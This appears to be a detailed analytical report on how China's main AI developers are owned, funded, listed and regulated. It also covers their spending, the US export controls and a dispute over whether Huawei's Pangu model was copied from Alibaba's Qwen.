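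Qwen can also reach customers through Alibaba's other products. Alibaba has built QwenWork into DingTalk, its workplace messaging service, and connected the Qwen app to Taobao. By Alibaba's count, 250 million people had first tried AI-assisted shopping through the Qwen app by August. DeepSeek had no such network of its own, but telecom operators and a phone maker that might provide one invested in its autumn funding round.

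Qwen belongs to the same group as China's largest AI cloud and a chip designer, so it doesn't need to bargain with an outside supplier for every server. But while Qwen is using a chip for training, the cloud can't rent it to a customer. As long as outside demand grows by more than 60 percent a year and US controls limit supply, Qwen's researchers have to compete for computers with the group's most successful business.

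Qwen's developers also answer to less patient owners than DeepSeek's do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls about 94 percent of its votes, and most of his first outside investors can't sell for five years. He told prospective investors that he was interested only in making the models more intelligent. At Alibaba each share carries one vote, and a partnership of senior managers has special rights to nominate directors, which protects the board from a shareholder revolt. Shareholders are free to sell, though, and by the November results Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had lost about 43 percent since the start of the year. Weak sales on its shopping sites surely contributed, so AI spending was not the only cause. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* reported that Alibaba's finance chief, Toby Xu, promised investors that the company would invest in AI with care, raise the return on capital and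 restore positive free cash flow as early as possible.

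## Zhipu and Moonshot: two start-ups with Tsinghua roots and different owners

Zhipu and Moonshot both have roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and both publish the weights of their main models. Neither has a shopping business or hedge fund to pay for its research, so both have had to sell shares to outsiders. Zhipu registered as a mainland Chinese company and took money from several city governments. Moonshot registered its parent holding company in the Cayman Islands and raised money from venture funds and internet companies, including Alibaba. If ownership decides how governments treat an AI developer, we would expect them to treat Zhipu and Moonshot differently.

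### From a Tsinghua laboratory to the Hong Kong exchange

The investor site Finterra (2026) traces Zhipu to Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, a research laboratory. Two of the laboratory's professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, founded the company in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Zhipu uses the name Z.ai abroad, and its shares trade as Knowledge Atlas Technology.

Before it listed, Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in eight funding rounds, according to an unofficial version of its prospectus that saranormous posted online. Its backers included the venture firms Legend Capital and Qiming, the payments company Ant Group, and the delivery company Meituan, which held 4.27 percent of Zhipu.

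Local governments also invested in Zhipu. A fund set up by the Beijing authorities bought a stake in 2024. In March 2025 Reuters reported three more deals within a month, with state-owned investors from Hangzhou (over 1 billion yuan), Zhuhai (500 million) and Chengdu (300 million). If all three paid in full, they supplied roughly a fifth of what Zhipu raised before its listing.

The founders still have the largest block of votes. Tang, Li, three colleagues and three partnerships agreed in April 2023 to vote together. They held 33.03 percent of the shares before the listing and 30.22 percent immediately after it. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026), the notice of a later share sale, puts the group at 29.84 percent in early July and 28.58 percent after the sale. Their position is much weaker than Liang Wenfeng's at DeepSeek, because Zhipu's other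 shareholders could outvote them if enough of them combined.

When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it was losing too much money to pass the exchange's ordinary profit test, so it used Chapter 18C, a set of listing rules for technology companies with heavy research spending. Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong* reported that the part of the offering reserved for the Hong Kong public was 1,159 times oversubscribed. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as a milestone that put the city at the front of the global race.

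The offering raised HK$4.9 billion ($625 million) after costs, and Zhipu had spent 93 percent of it by the end of June. On 9 July it arranged to sell another 19.78 million shares, less than half the number in the original offering, at HK$1,588 each. The new sale was worth about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), more than six times as much as the original offering raised.

Zhipu expects to spend the money it raised in July by the end of 2027. The total is about 27 billion yuan, or 1.5 billion a month, more than four times the company's average monthly research spending in early 2026. Some of it will go to acquisitions, loan repayments and general expenses, but Zhipu must still be planning a very large increase in computing.

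In June Caixin Global (2026) reported that Zhipu also planned to raise 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, where DeepSeek hopes to list. The plan's status is uncertain, because press reports claimed that Zhipu had withdrawn a preparatory filing and the company responded with Knowledge Atlas Technology's *CLARIFICATION ANNOUNCEMENT*.

### The Entity List designation

On 15 January 2025, a year before Zhipu's listing, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding the company and several subsidiaries to its Entity List. The department said they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but gave no examples. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it had already mastered the core technology of large models.

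Anyone sending Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the department refuses by default. The rules also cover American products sold from third countries and some foreign products made with US technology. They don't ban anyone from using Zhipu's models or owning its shares, and they don't freeze its money.

The designation had less effect on access to the most advanced chips than on access to ordinary servers, components and engineering software. Other US export controls already required a licence to ship those chips to any company in China, while an unlisted Chinese company can often buy the other products freely. The designation also matters when the US government allows Nvidia to sell a weaker chip in China, because a listed company still faces the presumption of refusal.

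The designation doesn't stop Zhipu from renting computers in China, and its accounts suggest that it is renting more. Its capital spending fell 83.8 percent in 2025, to 75 million yuan, which Quartr's summary of the results, *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company*, attributes to a change in how Zhipu obtains computing power. In the first half of 2026, fees for computing services were the main reason its cost of sales rose more than sevenfold. Zhipu has also moved more of its inference, the work of answering users' requests, onto Chinese chips.

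A separate US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI companies since January 2025. In its notice of 19 December 2025, Zhipu barred US persons covered by the rule from buying shares in its initial offering. In July 2026 it opened a further share sale to large American institutions, probably because the rule exempts securities that already trade on an exchange. By then a share cost nearly 14 times the original price, so the rule had kept American funds out of the most profitable part of the investment.

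### Fast growth, large losses

Zhipu has grown much faster since the designation than it did before.

| Million yuan | Revenue | Research spending | Research spending per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4.4 |
| January–June 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2.2 |

The figures up to 2024 come from the prospectus, as summarised in GMT8 Press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025), where "Wisdom Map" is a machine translation of Zhipu's name. The 2025 figures come from Caixin Global and Quartr, and the 2026 figures come from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (2026).

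Zhipu's main source of revenue changed within a year. In the first half of 2025, it earned 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers. A year later, 86.5 percent came from its API and related online services. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) attributes the change to programming tasks, which use a lot of text and therefore cost customers a lot. Zhipu doubled its average API price between January and August and continued to attract customers.

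The platform's growth probably depends on a few customers. Total use rose more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, while daily use by the ten largest customers rose 98-fold. If a few of those customers switched to Moonshot or DeepSeek, Zhipu's figures would look much less impressive.

Zhipu's first-half net loss shrank from 2.36 billion yuan to 2.07 billion, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reports, but its adjusted loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion, as Huxiu reports. The adjusted figure is the better guide to its business because it leaves out staff share awards and changes in the book value of financial instruments, which have little to do with selling AI. After paying the direct cost of its services, Zhipu had about 250 million yuan left, enough to cover an eighth of its research spending.

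The second half of 2026 should look better. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $1.6 billion in August, which works out to around $133 million for that month, nearly as much as the revenue for the whole first half. Investors had been even more optimistic on 22 June, when the share price peaked and the company was worth more than HK$1 trillion. By the end of August the share price had fallen by about 60 percent, but it was still ten times the offer price.

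The Entity List may still have harmed Zhipu. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax had both raised API prices because demand was strong and computing power was scarce, so Zhipu could probably have sold more with better access to chips. But the designation did not cut Zhipu off from customers or capital, and the three city deals of March 2025 came within ten weeks of it.

### Moonshot and its investors

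Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. He studied at Tsinghua, where he wrote papers with Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, and then went to Carnegie Mellon University. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, adds that he worked at Google and Meta and was later a professor at Tsinghua. He named the company after Pink Floyd's album *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

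Moonshot's main backers include Alibaba, Tencent and two venture firms, IDG Capital and HSG, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). HSG was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated. Alibaba invested early and told its shareholders in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36 percent. Later funding rounds must have reduced that share. Alibaba owns part of a company whose models compete with its own Qwen models, and Tencent has also backed a competitor, as it has with DeepSeek.

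State capital reached Moonshot in May 2026, when the company raised more than $2 billion from Meituan, China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. China Mobile, the state telecom operator, later backed DeepSeek too, and Meituan was already a shareholder in Zhipu. The two start-ups' early funding had differed, but by that summer it made little sense to describe Zhipu as the state-backed company and Moonshot as the foreign-backed one.

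Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. That was perhaps a third of Zhipu's, which had reached $1 billion by early July. The comparison is rough because Zhipu is a listed company that publishes accounts, while Moonshot's figures come from unnamed people with knowledge of a private share sale.

The release of Kimi K3 in mid-July changed Moonshot's valuation. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said it was better overall than any competing model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Within a week, Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* that the company was about to close one round at a valuation of $30 billion and wanted to start another in August at up to $50 billion.

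Moonshot's funding round at a $30 billion valuation was already nearly complete when K3 came out, so the model better explains the later jump to $50 billion. By early September Moonshot was raising money at that higher valuation, about 167 times its June recurring revenue. Zhipu's market value at the end of August was about 44 times its August recurring revenue. K3 brought in many new users, so Moonshot's true multiple in September was surely lower, but investors were still paying more per dollar of sales than at Zhipu.

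Moonshot then filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, a process that lets the exchange examine a draft prospectus before the public sees it. Early reports put the target at $3 billion. A day later Bloomberg reported a target of as much as $5 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*). The banks working on the sale included Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and China's CICC. The following week Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, reported that Moonshot might also list in Shanghai, partly because it needed cash and partly because so many companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

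### How a red-chip structure works

Moonshot had to rebuild its legal structure to get that far. Like many Chinese start-ups with foreign investors, it had used a red-chip structure, in which a company registered abroad controls a business in China. Founders usually build one in five steps:

1. They register a holding company in a low-tax jurisdiction, most often the Cayman Islands.
2. Investors pay the holding company in dollars and receive its shares. These are often preferred shares, whose owners get their money back first if someone buys the business or it closes.
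3. The holding company sets up a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which sets up another in mainland China.
4. The mainland subsidiary takes control of the business that employs the engineers and holds the Chinese licences. It can buy that business outright. Where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, as it does for some internet services, it signs contracts that give it the profits and the power to make decisions, while Chinese citizens remain the owners on paper.
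5. When the business is large enough, the Cayman company lists in Hong Kong or New York, and the investors sell their shares there.

Foreign funds liked this because they never had to own shares in a mainland company. Cayman law follows English legal traditions that their lawyers know, and it lets investors write detailed protections into the shares. The shares are sold outside China, so a fund can take its dollars home without Chinese approval for the transfer. Start-ups liked it too, since it gave them access to far more money. Until March 2023, a company with an offshore parent also did not need Chinese approval to list abroad.

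The structure has a drawback for Beijing because the legal owner of a Chinese AI company is in a foreign jurisdiction, and the money it raises abroad can stay outside China.

To undo a red-chip structure, investors exchange their Cayman shares for direct stakes in the Chinese company, or sell them. The company cancels any control contracts, the Chinese business becomes the parent, and the owners close the empty holding company. The process takes months, and the exchange can produce tax bills. Foreign funds that stay invested then hold shares governed by Chinese company law, which makes it harder to take money out.

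### The 2026 crackdown

From March 2023, new rules required red-chip companies to get approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) before listing abroad. In March 2026 the commission told Reuters that it was examining whether red-chip structures were necessary and compliant, especially those set up after the 2023 rules.

Moonshot had begun to dismantle its offshore structure by May 2026, two months before Kimi K3. In September, Osawa reported in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that the company had restructured to unwind it. The last step was to dissolve the Cayman holding company ahead of the listing, which Seyfferth (2026) reported was under way on 14 November in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*.

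A week later the commission took a much stricter position. AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials had told law firms they would not approve overseas listings by such companies unless the companies first moved their registration to China. Some applicants had kept asking for exceptions after the March warning, and most had failed to show why they needed an offshore parent.

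The opening of the story could give the impression that Beijing had banned every red-chip listing. The guidance is narrower. It covers red-chip companies established after the 2023 rules, and it leaves them free to list abroad once they have a Chinese parent. For the main start-ups it works out roughly like this:

| Developer | Founded | Parent company registered in | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
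| Zhipu | 2019 | Mainland China | Never a red chip; listed in January |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Cayman Islands | Older than the cut-off; listed in January |
| Moonshot | Early 2023 | Cayman Islands, moving to China | Close to the cut-off; dissolving its offshore parent |
| StepFun | 2023 | Offshore, moving to China | Must finish the move before it can list abroad |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Mainland China | Never a red chip; preparing to list in Shanghai |

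Moonshot started in early 2023, and it is not publicly known whether its Cayman company is slightly older or slightly younger than the rules. That would determine whether the guidance applied, but the question no longer matters because Moonshot moved anyway. The guidance is confidential, so lawyers have no published text to settle a borderline case. Reuters based its report on unnamed sources, and the commission did not immediately comment.

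The approval figures support the report. The commission approved Hong Kong listings for only six red-chip companies in the first eleven months or so of 2026, down from 50 in 2025 by Reuters' count. The figure of 50 is doubtful, because the law firm Han Kun found that only a fifth of that year's 131 approvals, about 26, involved any kind of offshore parent. Even from 26, approvals fell by at least three-quarters. Officials had evidently become much less willing to approve red chips before they told the law firms.

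### What ownership predicts

State investment poorly explains Washington's treatment of these companies. Zhipu had some public investors when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, but the three large city deals came afterwards, and the department's stated reason was military research, not ownership. The investment and the listing may still be indirectly connected. Zhipu's early business consisted largely of installing models for Chinese institutions, and its prospectus lists public-sector bodies among the customers. Such work could attract both government investors and American suspicion, though one company is too little evidence to tell whether the investors or the work mattered more to Washington.

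US officials have also scrutinised Moonshot, despite its American connections, over alleged misuse of American technology, including distillation. In the same months, American banks were preparing its share sale and American cloud companies were negotiating to host Kimi. US export controls have restricted chips and never capital, as Constantin argues, but the Treasury's investment rule kept US persons out of Zhipu's initial offering. Washington can therefore restrict capital too, though it has done so on a smaller scale than it has restricted chips.

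Regulators in Beijing have given more weight to where a company is registered than to its investors' nationality. Zhipu could list without restructuring because its parent was already a Chinese company. A private company with a Chinese parent and no government shareholders would have had the same advantage. Moonshot could keep its venture backers but had to give up its Cayman parent. The commission made no visible exception for Moonshot after China Mobile invested.

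MiniMax's case suggests that timing also matters. It went public with a Cayman parent in the same month as Zhipu, two months before the commission announced that it was examining such structures. A similar company founded two years later would now have to move its legal home to China before listing.

State investors may still help a developer in other ways, such as by helping it win public contracts or rent cheap office space. An early investment from a city government is therefore some evidence of good local connections, but little evidence of whether national regulators will approve a listing. Even a Chinese parent company may not be enough for Moonshot to get approval, because the commission has slowed approvals for AI, chip and robot companies since September. Nearly 600 applications were pending in Hong Kong at the end of October.

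## ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei: developers inside large companies

Four other large companies train general-purpose models with money from older businesses, as Alibaba does. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, Baidu runs a search engine, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and publishes games, and Huawei makes telecom equipment, phones and AI chips. In 2024 and 2025, all four had far more money and customers than DeepSeek, Zhipu or Moonshot, yet smaller companies trained many of China's best models.

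| Company | Who develops the models | What pays for them | Open weights? | What the company wants from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Seed, a separate division | Advertising and online shopping | Flagships closed, some smaller models open | The strongest model it can build, for Doubao and business customers |
| Baidu | Two departments under the founder | Search advertising, increasingly cloud | Ernie 4.5 open, Ernie 5.0 closed at launch | Cloud revenue and a successor to search advertising |
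| Tencent | A rebuilt Hunyuan team, plus a WeChat team | Games, advertising and payments | Yes for the Hy4 series | Assistants for WeChat and office work |
| Huawei | Noah's Ark Lab and product teams | Equipment, phones and chips | Yes, including training code | Customers for its Ascend chips |

### ByteDance

The head of Seed reports directly to ByteDance's top management, and Seed's staff have their own share scheme, named after the Doubao assistant. In early 2025 Seed set up Seed Edge, a long-term research group that it exempted from targets and performance reviews. Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers, gave these details in a talk on 3 December 2026. According to 邓 and 张 (2026) in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, it was the first time a Seed manager had set out the division's strategy in public.

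ByteDance is a private company, so figures for its spending come mostly from unnamed sources. In early May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had increased its capital budget for the year and would give Chinese chips a larger share. By the end of the month, Bloomberg had reported that managers were considering $70 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027, four times the 2025 figure. At $70 billion, ByteDance would spend about twice as fast as Alibaba. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, although revenue rose by around 30 percent, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

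ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed and offers them through Doubao and its cloud service. It has less need than a start-up to attract attention by giving models away, because Doubao already had more than 100 million daily users by the end of 2025, according to Chinese press reports. In September, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised to put more resources into attracting business customers as agents become practical, Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* reported.

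ByteDance publishes smaller models and research tools, and its rivals use them. Huawei used ByteDance's VeRL software as the base for its reinforcement learning code, which handles a stage of training that rewards good answers. Zhu also credited Seed's research on connections between a model's layers with inspiring DeepSeek's mHC design, which Huawei then adopted in its Pangu model.

In July 2026 ByteDance's leaders told Seed's staff that the division would not use distillation. Zhu said that Seed had discussed it and accepted that it was the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but he gave two reasons for refusing. Models' written reasoning is likely to become harder to read, and so less useful to copy. Distilled data also hides mistakes, because adding a lot of it late in training improves the model quickly and leaves researchers unable to tell whether the earlier stages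 went well. The second reason is a good one for a company that wants to overtake its rivals eventually. But the policy is also convenient while US officials are scrutinising Chinese developers over distillation, and outsiders can't easily check whether Seed follows it.

Zhu admitted that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited an industry guess that the leading US developers train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as much as Chinese companies, and that AI models wrote at least half of that text. Producing 100 trillion usable tokens this way might take enough computing to generate 1,000 trillion. Zhu said Seed's next model will be much larger than its current one. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) had given a possible size of 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice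 that of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Baidu

Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, before any other large Chinese internet company released a comparable product. Its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones and would cost less to run at the same quality. He also said that closed models were backed by a business that could pay for researchers and computing.

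DeepSeek's success in early 2025 undermined this argument. In February 2025 Baidu promised to open its next generation of models, and on 30 June it published the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family. Li told investors that DeepSeek had taught Baidu how much open release helps a model to spread. But Ernie 5.0, launched in November 2025, was closed, and customers could use it only through Baidu's own services. The same month the company created two model departments, one for basic models and one for applications, with both heads reporting to Li.

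Baidu has less room for error than the other three because its main business, advertising, is shrinking. Advertising revenue fell 22 percent in a year to 11.9 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and the Baidu app lost about 104 million of its 708 million monthly users, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). Baidu classifies more than half of its core business's revenue as AI revenue, but most of this comes from renting out computing infrastructure. Revenue from those rentals grew 94 percent to 8.2 billion yuan, while revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion.

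As at Alibaba, growth in Baidu's cloud business is weak evidence of demand for the company's own models. Income from outside customers who pay by the token rose more than twelvefold, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). But the growth rate was published without the amount of income, and Baidu's platform also offers other developers' models.

In its February 2026 results announcement, Baidu confirmed a plan to spin off its chip unit, Kunlunxin, and list it separately. A listing would let Kunlunxin raise money without depending on Baidu's advertising income, and its new shareholders would presumably want it to sell chips to Baidu's competitors.

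### Tencent

In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. It rebuilt the Hunyuan model team from scratch and began to replace the team's training infrastructure in February 2026. It then released a new model about every two months: a preview of Hy3 (Hy is short for Hunyuan) in April, the full version in July, a preview of Hy4 in August and the full Hy4 on 4 November. 第一财经's *腾讯选择做AI公司* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that before these two generations the company hadn't known whether its spending on training would produce a valuable model.

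IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reported that Hy4, at its release, ranked first among Chinese models and among open models worldwide on Agent Arena, which compares models on agent tasks. Tencent released a cheaper version, Hy4 Flash, on 16 November. It has 224 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time, and in Tencent's own tests it completed a task at a twentieth of Hy4's cost. Tencent released the weights publicly two days later, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026).

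卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, calculates from Tencent's accounts that its new AI products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the third quarter, up from 8.8 billion in the first. Only about 2 billion of that arose before research and overheads, so most of it seems to come from developing models and products. Tencent's research budget across all its businesses was 32.4 billion yuan, more than Baidu's entire revenue for the quarter. Payments for capital equipment more than tripled to 65.1 billion, and heavy advance payments for computing helped turn net cash of 58.2 billion yuan into net debt of 13.7 billion. Tencent can easily afford this, because its stakes in listed companies alone are worth more than 500 billion yuan.

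Tencent's highest-earning new product is WorkBuddy, an office agent launched in March 2026. It has more than 10 million daily users, and Tencent put its annualised revenue at over $500 million in November. Some of that revenue goes to other developers, because WorkBuddy also runs their models. Lau called WorkBuddy the biggest customer of almost every open-weight model in China.

Lau said that Tencent's consumer chatbot, Yuanbao, had been less successful than the company expected and that Tencent had cut its spending sharply. The company is now concentrating on Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat with 30 million daily users, about 2 percent of WeChat's 1.4 billion monthly users. WeChat's own team built a small model for Xiaowei so that Tencent could eventually afford to offer it to every WeChat user.

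第一财经 reports that Tencent also owns shares in nearly all the leading Chinese model companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun. Its 20 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek is not much more than its own AI products lost in one quarter. If Hunyuan falls behind, Tencent can run a better model in WorkBuddy and may own part of the company that made it, so the shares are a form of insurance. They don't give Tencent much control, since it has no votes at DeepSeek. Zhu said ByteDance, by contrast, had not invested in any other general-purpose model company because it wanted to concentrate its resources on training larger models of its own.

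### Huawei

Huawei's Pangu models partly serve as demonstrations for its Ascend chips. The company describes openPangu, its brand for open models, as a practical guide to using Ascend well. It published the weights of a small openPangu 2.0 model in June 2026 and a large one, with 505 billion parameters, in July. 李 (2026) reports in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* that Huawei added the training code in September. Companies that buy Ascend chips can therefore copy Huawei's methods as well as use its models. Version 2.1, which reached Huawei's cloud on 15 November, is better at writing apps for Huawei's operating system and low-level code for Ascend, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026). Reports earlier that month that the cloud business was dropping Pangu altogether were a misreading, according to 每日经济新闻.

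In June, Yu Chengdong, who runs Huawei's consumer business and chairs its product investment committee, promised to make Pangu the best model in the world. When people asked why the large version was so small by current standards, he said Huawei had supplied much of its computing to other Chinese companies and kept only a limited amount, 凤凰网科技 reported. He added that computing was expensive and that Huawei cared more about speed. The model was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, around a sixth of the amount Zhu mentioned for US developers. 智东西 reported in *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) that the model trails the leading models on complex software tasks and that its technical report does not compare it with other developers' models.

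By late September, people had downloaded the large model 8,834 times from AtomGit, a Chinese hosting site. That is a small number for a company of Huawei's size, though the count excludes downloads from Hugging Face, the main international site.

### Did Huawei copy Qwen?

Huawei published an earlier model, Pangu Pro MoE, on 30 June 2025 and said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub that accused Huawei of starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), suggests that Huawei used "upcycling", which means copying parts of an ordinary model to make the sub-networks of a mixture of experts, then continuing the training.

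Their test compares attention matrices, the grids of parameters that a model uses to decide which earlier words matter for the next one. Each layer of a model has four:

1. For every layer, they measured how widely the numbers in each matrix spread around their average (the standard deviation). This gave four curves per model, each running from the first layer to the last.
2. They rescaled the curves so that only their shape counted.
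3. They calculated how closely the curves of two models matched, where 1 is a perfect match.

The similarity scores for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 across the four curves and averaged 0.927. Most pairs in a group of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The test also found strong similarities in pairs in which one model was known to come from the other, including a pair with an older Qwen model that Alibaba had made by upcycling.

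Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that Pangu was not based on further training of another company's model and had important innovations in its design. HonestAGI had also pointed to a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Huawei replied that it had drawn on other open-source code and followed the usual standards for doing so, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Developers often reuse the software that runs a model without taking its weights, so this is a reasonable explanation for the notice, but it doesn't explain the correlation.

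The correlation is suspicious, but it doesn't prove copying. The sample was only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than it looks. Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues could only guess how Huawei would have made the change. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on a later tool for tracing models, cites the dispute to warn that such a score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. The accusers were also hard to assess. The author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reported. Saved copies of Pangu from early in its training could settle whether Huawei copied Qwen.

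Qwen2.5-14B's licence lets anyone modify and republish the model with proper credit, so Huawei could have built on it openly. The accusation was damaging because Huawei was presenting Pangu as proof that Ascend chips could train a large model from scratch.

### Why the smaller companies got ahead

Total spending doesn't explain it. Baidu put more than 100 billion yuan into AI between March 2023 and late 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss*. Zhipu spent about 5.9 billion on research in the same three calendar years. Baidu's figure surely covers much more than language models, but it is about seventeen times Zhipu's, so Baidu could have spent most of it on other things and still matched Zhipu. Large companies weren't bound to fall behind either, because Alibaba's Qwen was among the best open models throughout this period.

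Many people, including Tencent's own managers, blame bureaucracy. At an internal meeting in November 2026, the managers called for a flatter organisation, smaller teams and an end to departments guarding their territory. Lau cites the Hunyuan team as an example because it reached the top Chinese rank within a year of starting again. But Tencent was also hiring expensive researchers and buying far more computing at the time, so it's unclear how much the reorganisation contributed to its recovery. ByteDance had made Seed a separate division from the start and still didn't gain a clear lead over DeepSeek.

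Product pressure is a better explanation for Baidu. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on search advertisements, so improving Ernie threatened the income that funded it. Baidu says it now puts users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term revenue, which is partly why its newer AI advertising products earned 15 percent less in the third quarter than a year earlier. ByteDance evidently worried about product pressure too, since it exempted Seed Edge from targets. But products can also help research. Tencent developed Hy4 together with WorkBuddy, whose users give the model the long, practical tasks that developers now want it to master.

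Talent better explains how the large companies caught up than why they were late. They could always pay more, but it was easier to know whom to hire after DeepSeek's papers had made its researchers famous. ByteDance and Tencent both hired from DeepSeek, and they also compete with each other for staff. DoNews reported that more than 70 people left ByteDance's Seed team in the year to April 2026, and that 30 of them went to Tencent.

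The large companies owned more chips than DeepSeek but also had more uses for them. They had to run recommendation systems, answer chatbot users and serve cloud customers, while DeepSeek could devote most of its computers to research. Yu's remark about Pangu is direct evidence of these competing demands at Huawei, though it dates from 2026 and Huawei is unusual because it also supplies chips. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance don't publish how they divided their chips in 2024 and 2025, but competing demands are probably the best explanation for why a much larger budget didn't produce a better model. Product pressure added to these demands, because every new user needs computing that could have gone into training.

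### Whether the gap remains

By late 2026 the smaller companies no longer had a clear lead over all the large ones. Moonshot was still close behind the leading US developers in October, but Tencent's Hy4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had launched at or near the top of other rankings. These rankings measure different things, and a first place at launch may last only weeks. Baidu and Huawei have no comparable recent result. ByteDance is harder to judge because outsiders can test its flagship models only through its own services.

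The cost of the largest models now favours companies with big budgets. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI financing gap* that China's technology giants have doubled their AI spending to $139 billion, and that DeepSeek's founder has said his company can't afford to train the largest models. DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026 together would not match ByteDance's budget for one year.

A large company's money is less useful if the company can't buy chips with it. The US export controls announced on 16 November require a licence when data centres outside China provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Lau said the rule had set back everyone in China and that the next Hunyuan model would probably take longer. Tencent is already withdrawing from some of the computing contracts it paid for in advance.

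## StepFun's halted listing and the other levers of the party-state

StepFun, the Shanghai start-up that develops the Step models, suspended its plan to list in Hong Kong soon after the Communist Party's discipline commission announced on 24 November 2026 that it was investigating Shanghai's top official. Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, halted its own listing at about the same time. Reuters first reported the suspensions on 4 December, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, and Lianhe Zaobao's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026) covers them in detail. Reuters had not established wrongdoing by either company, according to Faisal's *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (2026).

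The official is Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior party leaders. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), the party commission and its state counterpart, the National Commission of Supervision, suspect him of severe violations of discipline and laws. The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026) notes that the phrase is a common euphemism for corruption. The authorities have given no details. Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026) that he had no idea why Chen was under investigation.

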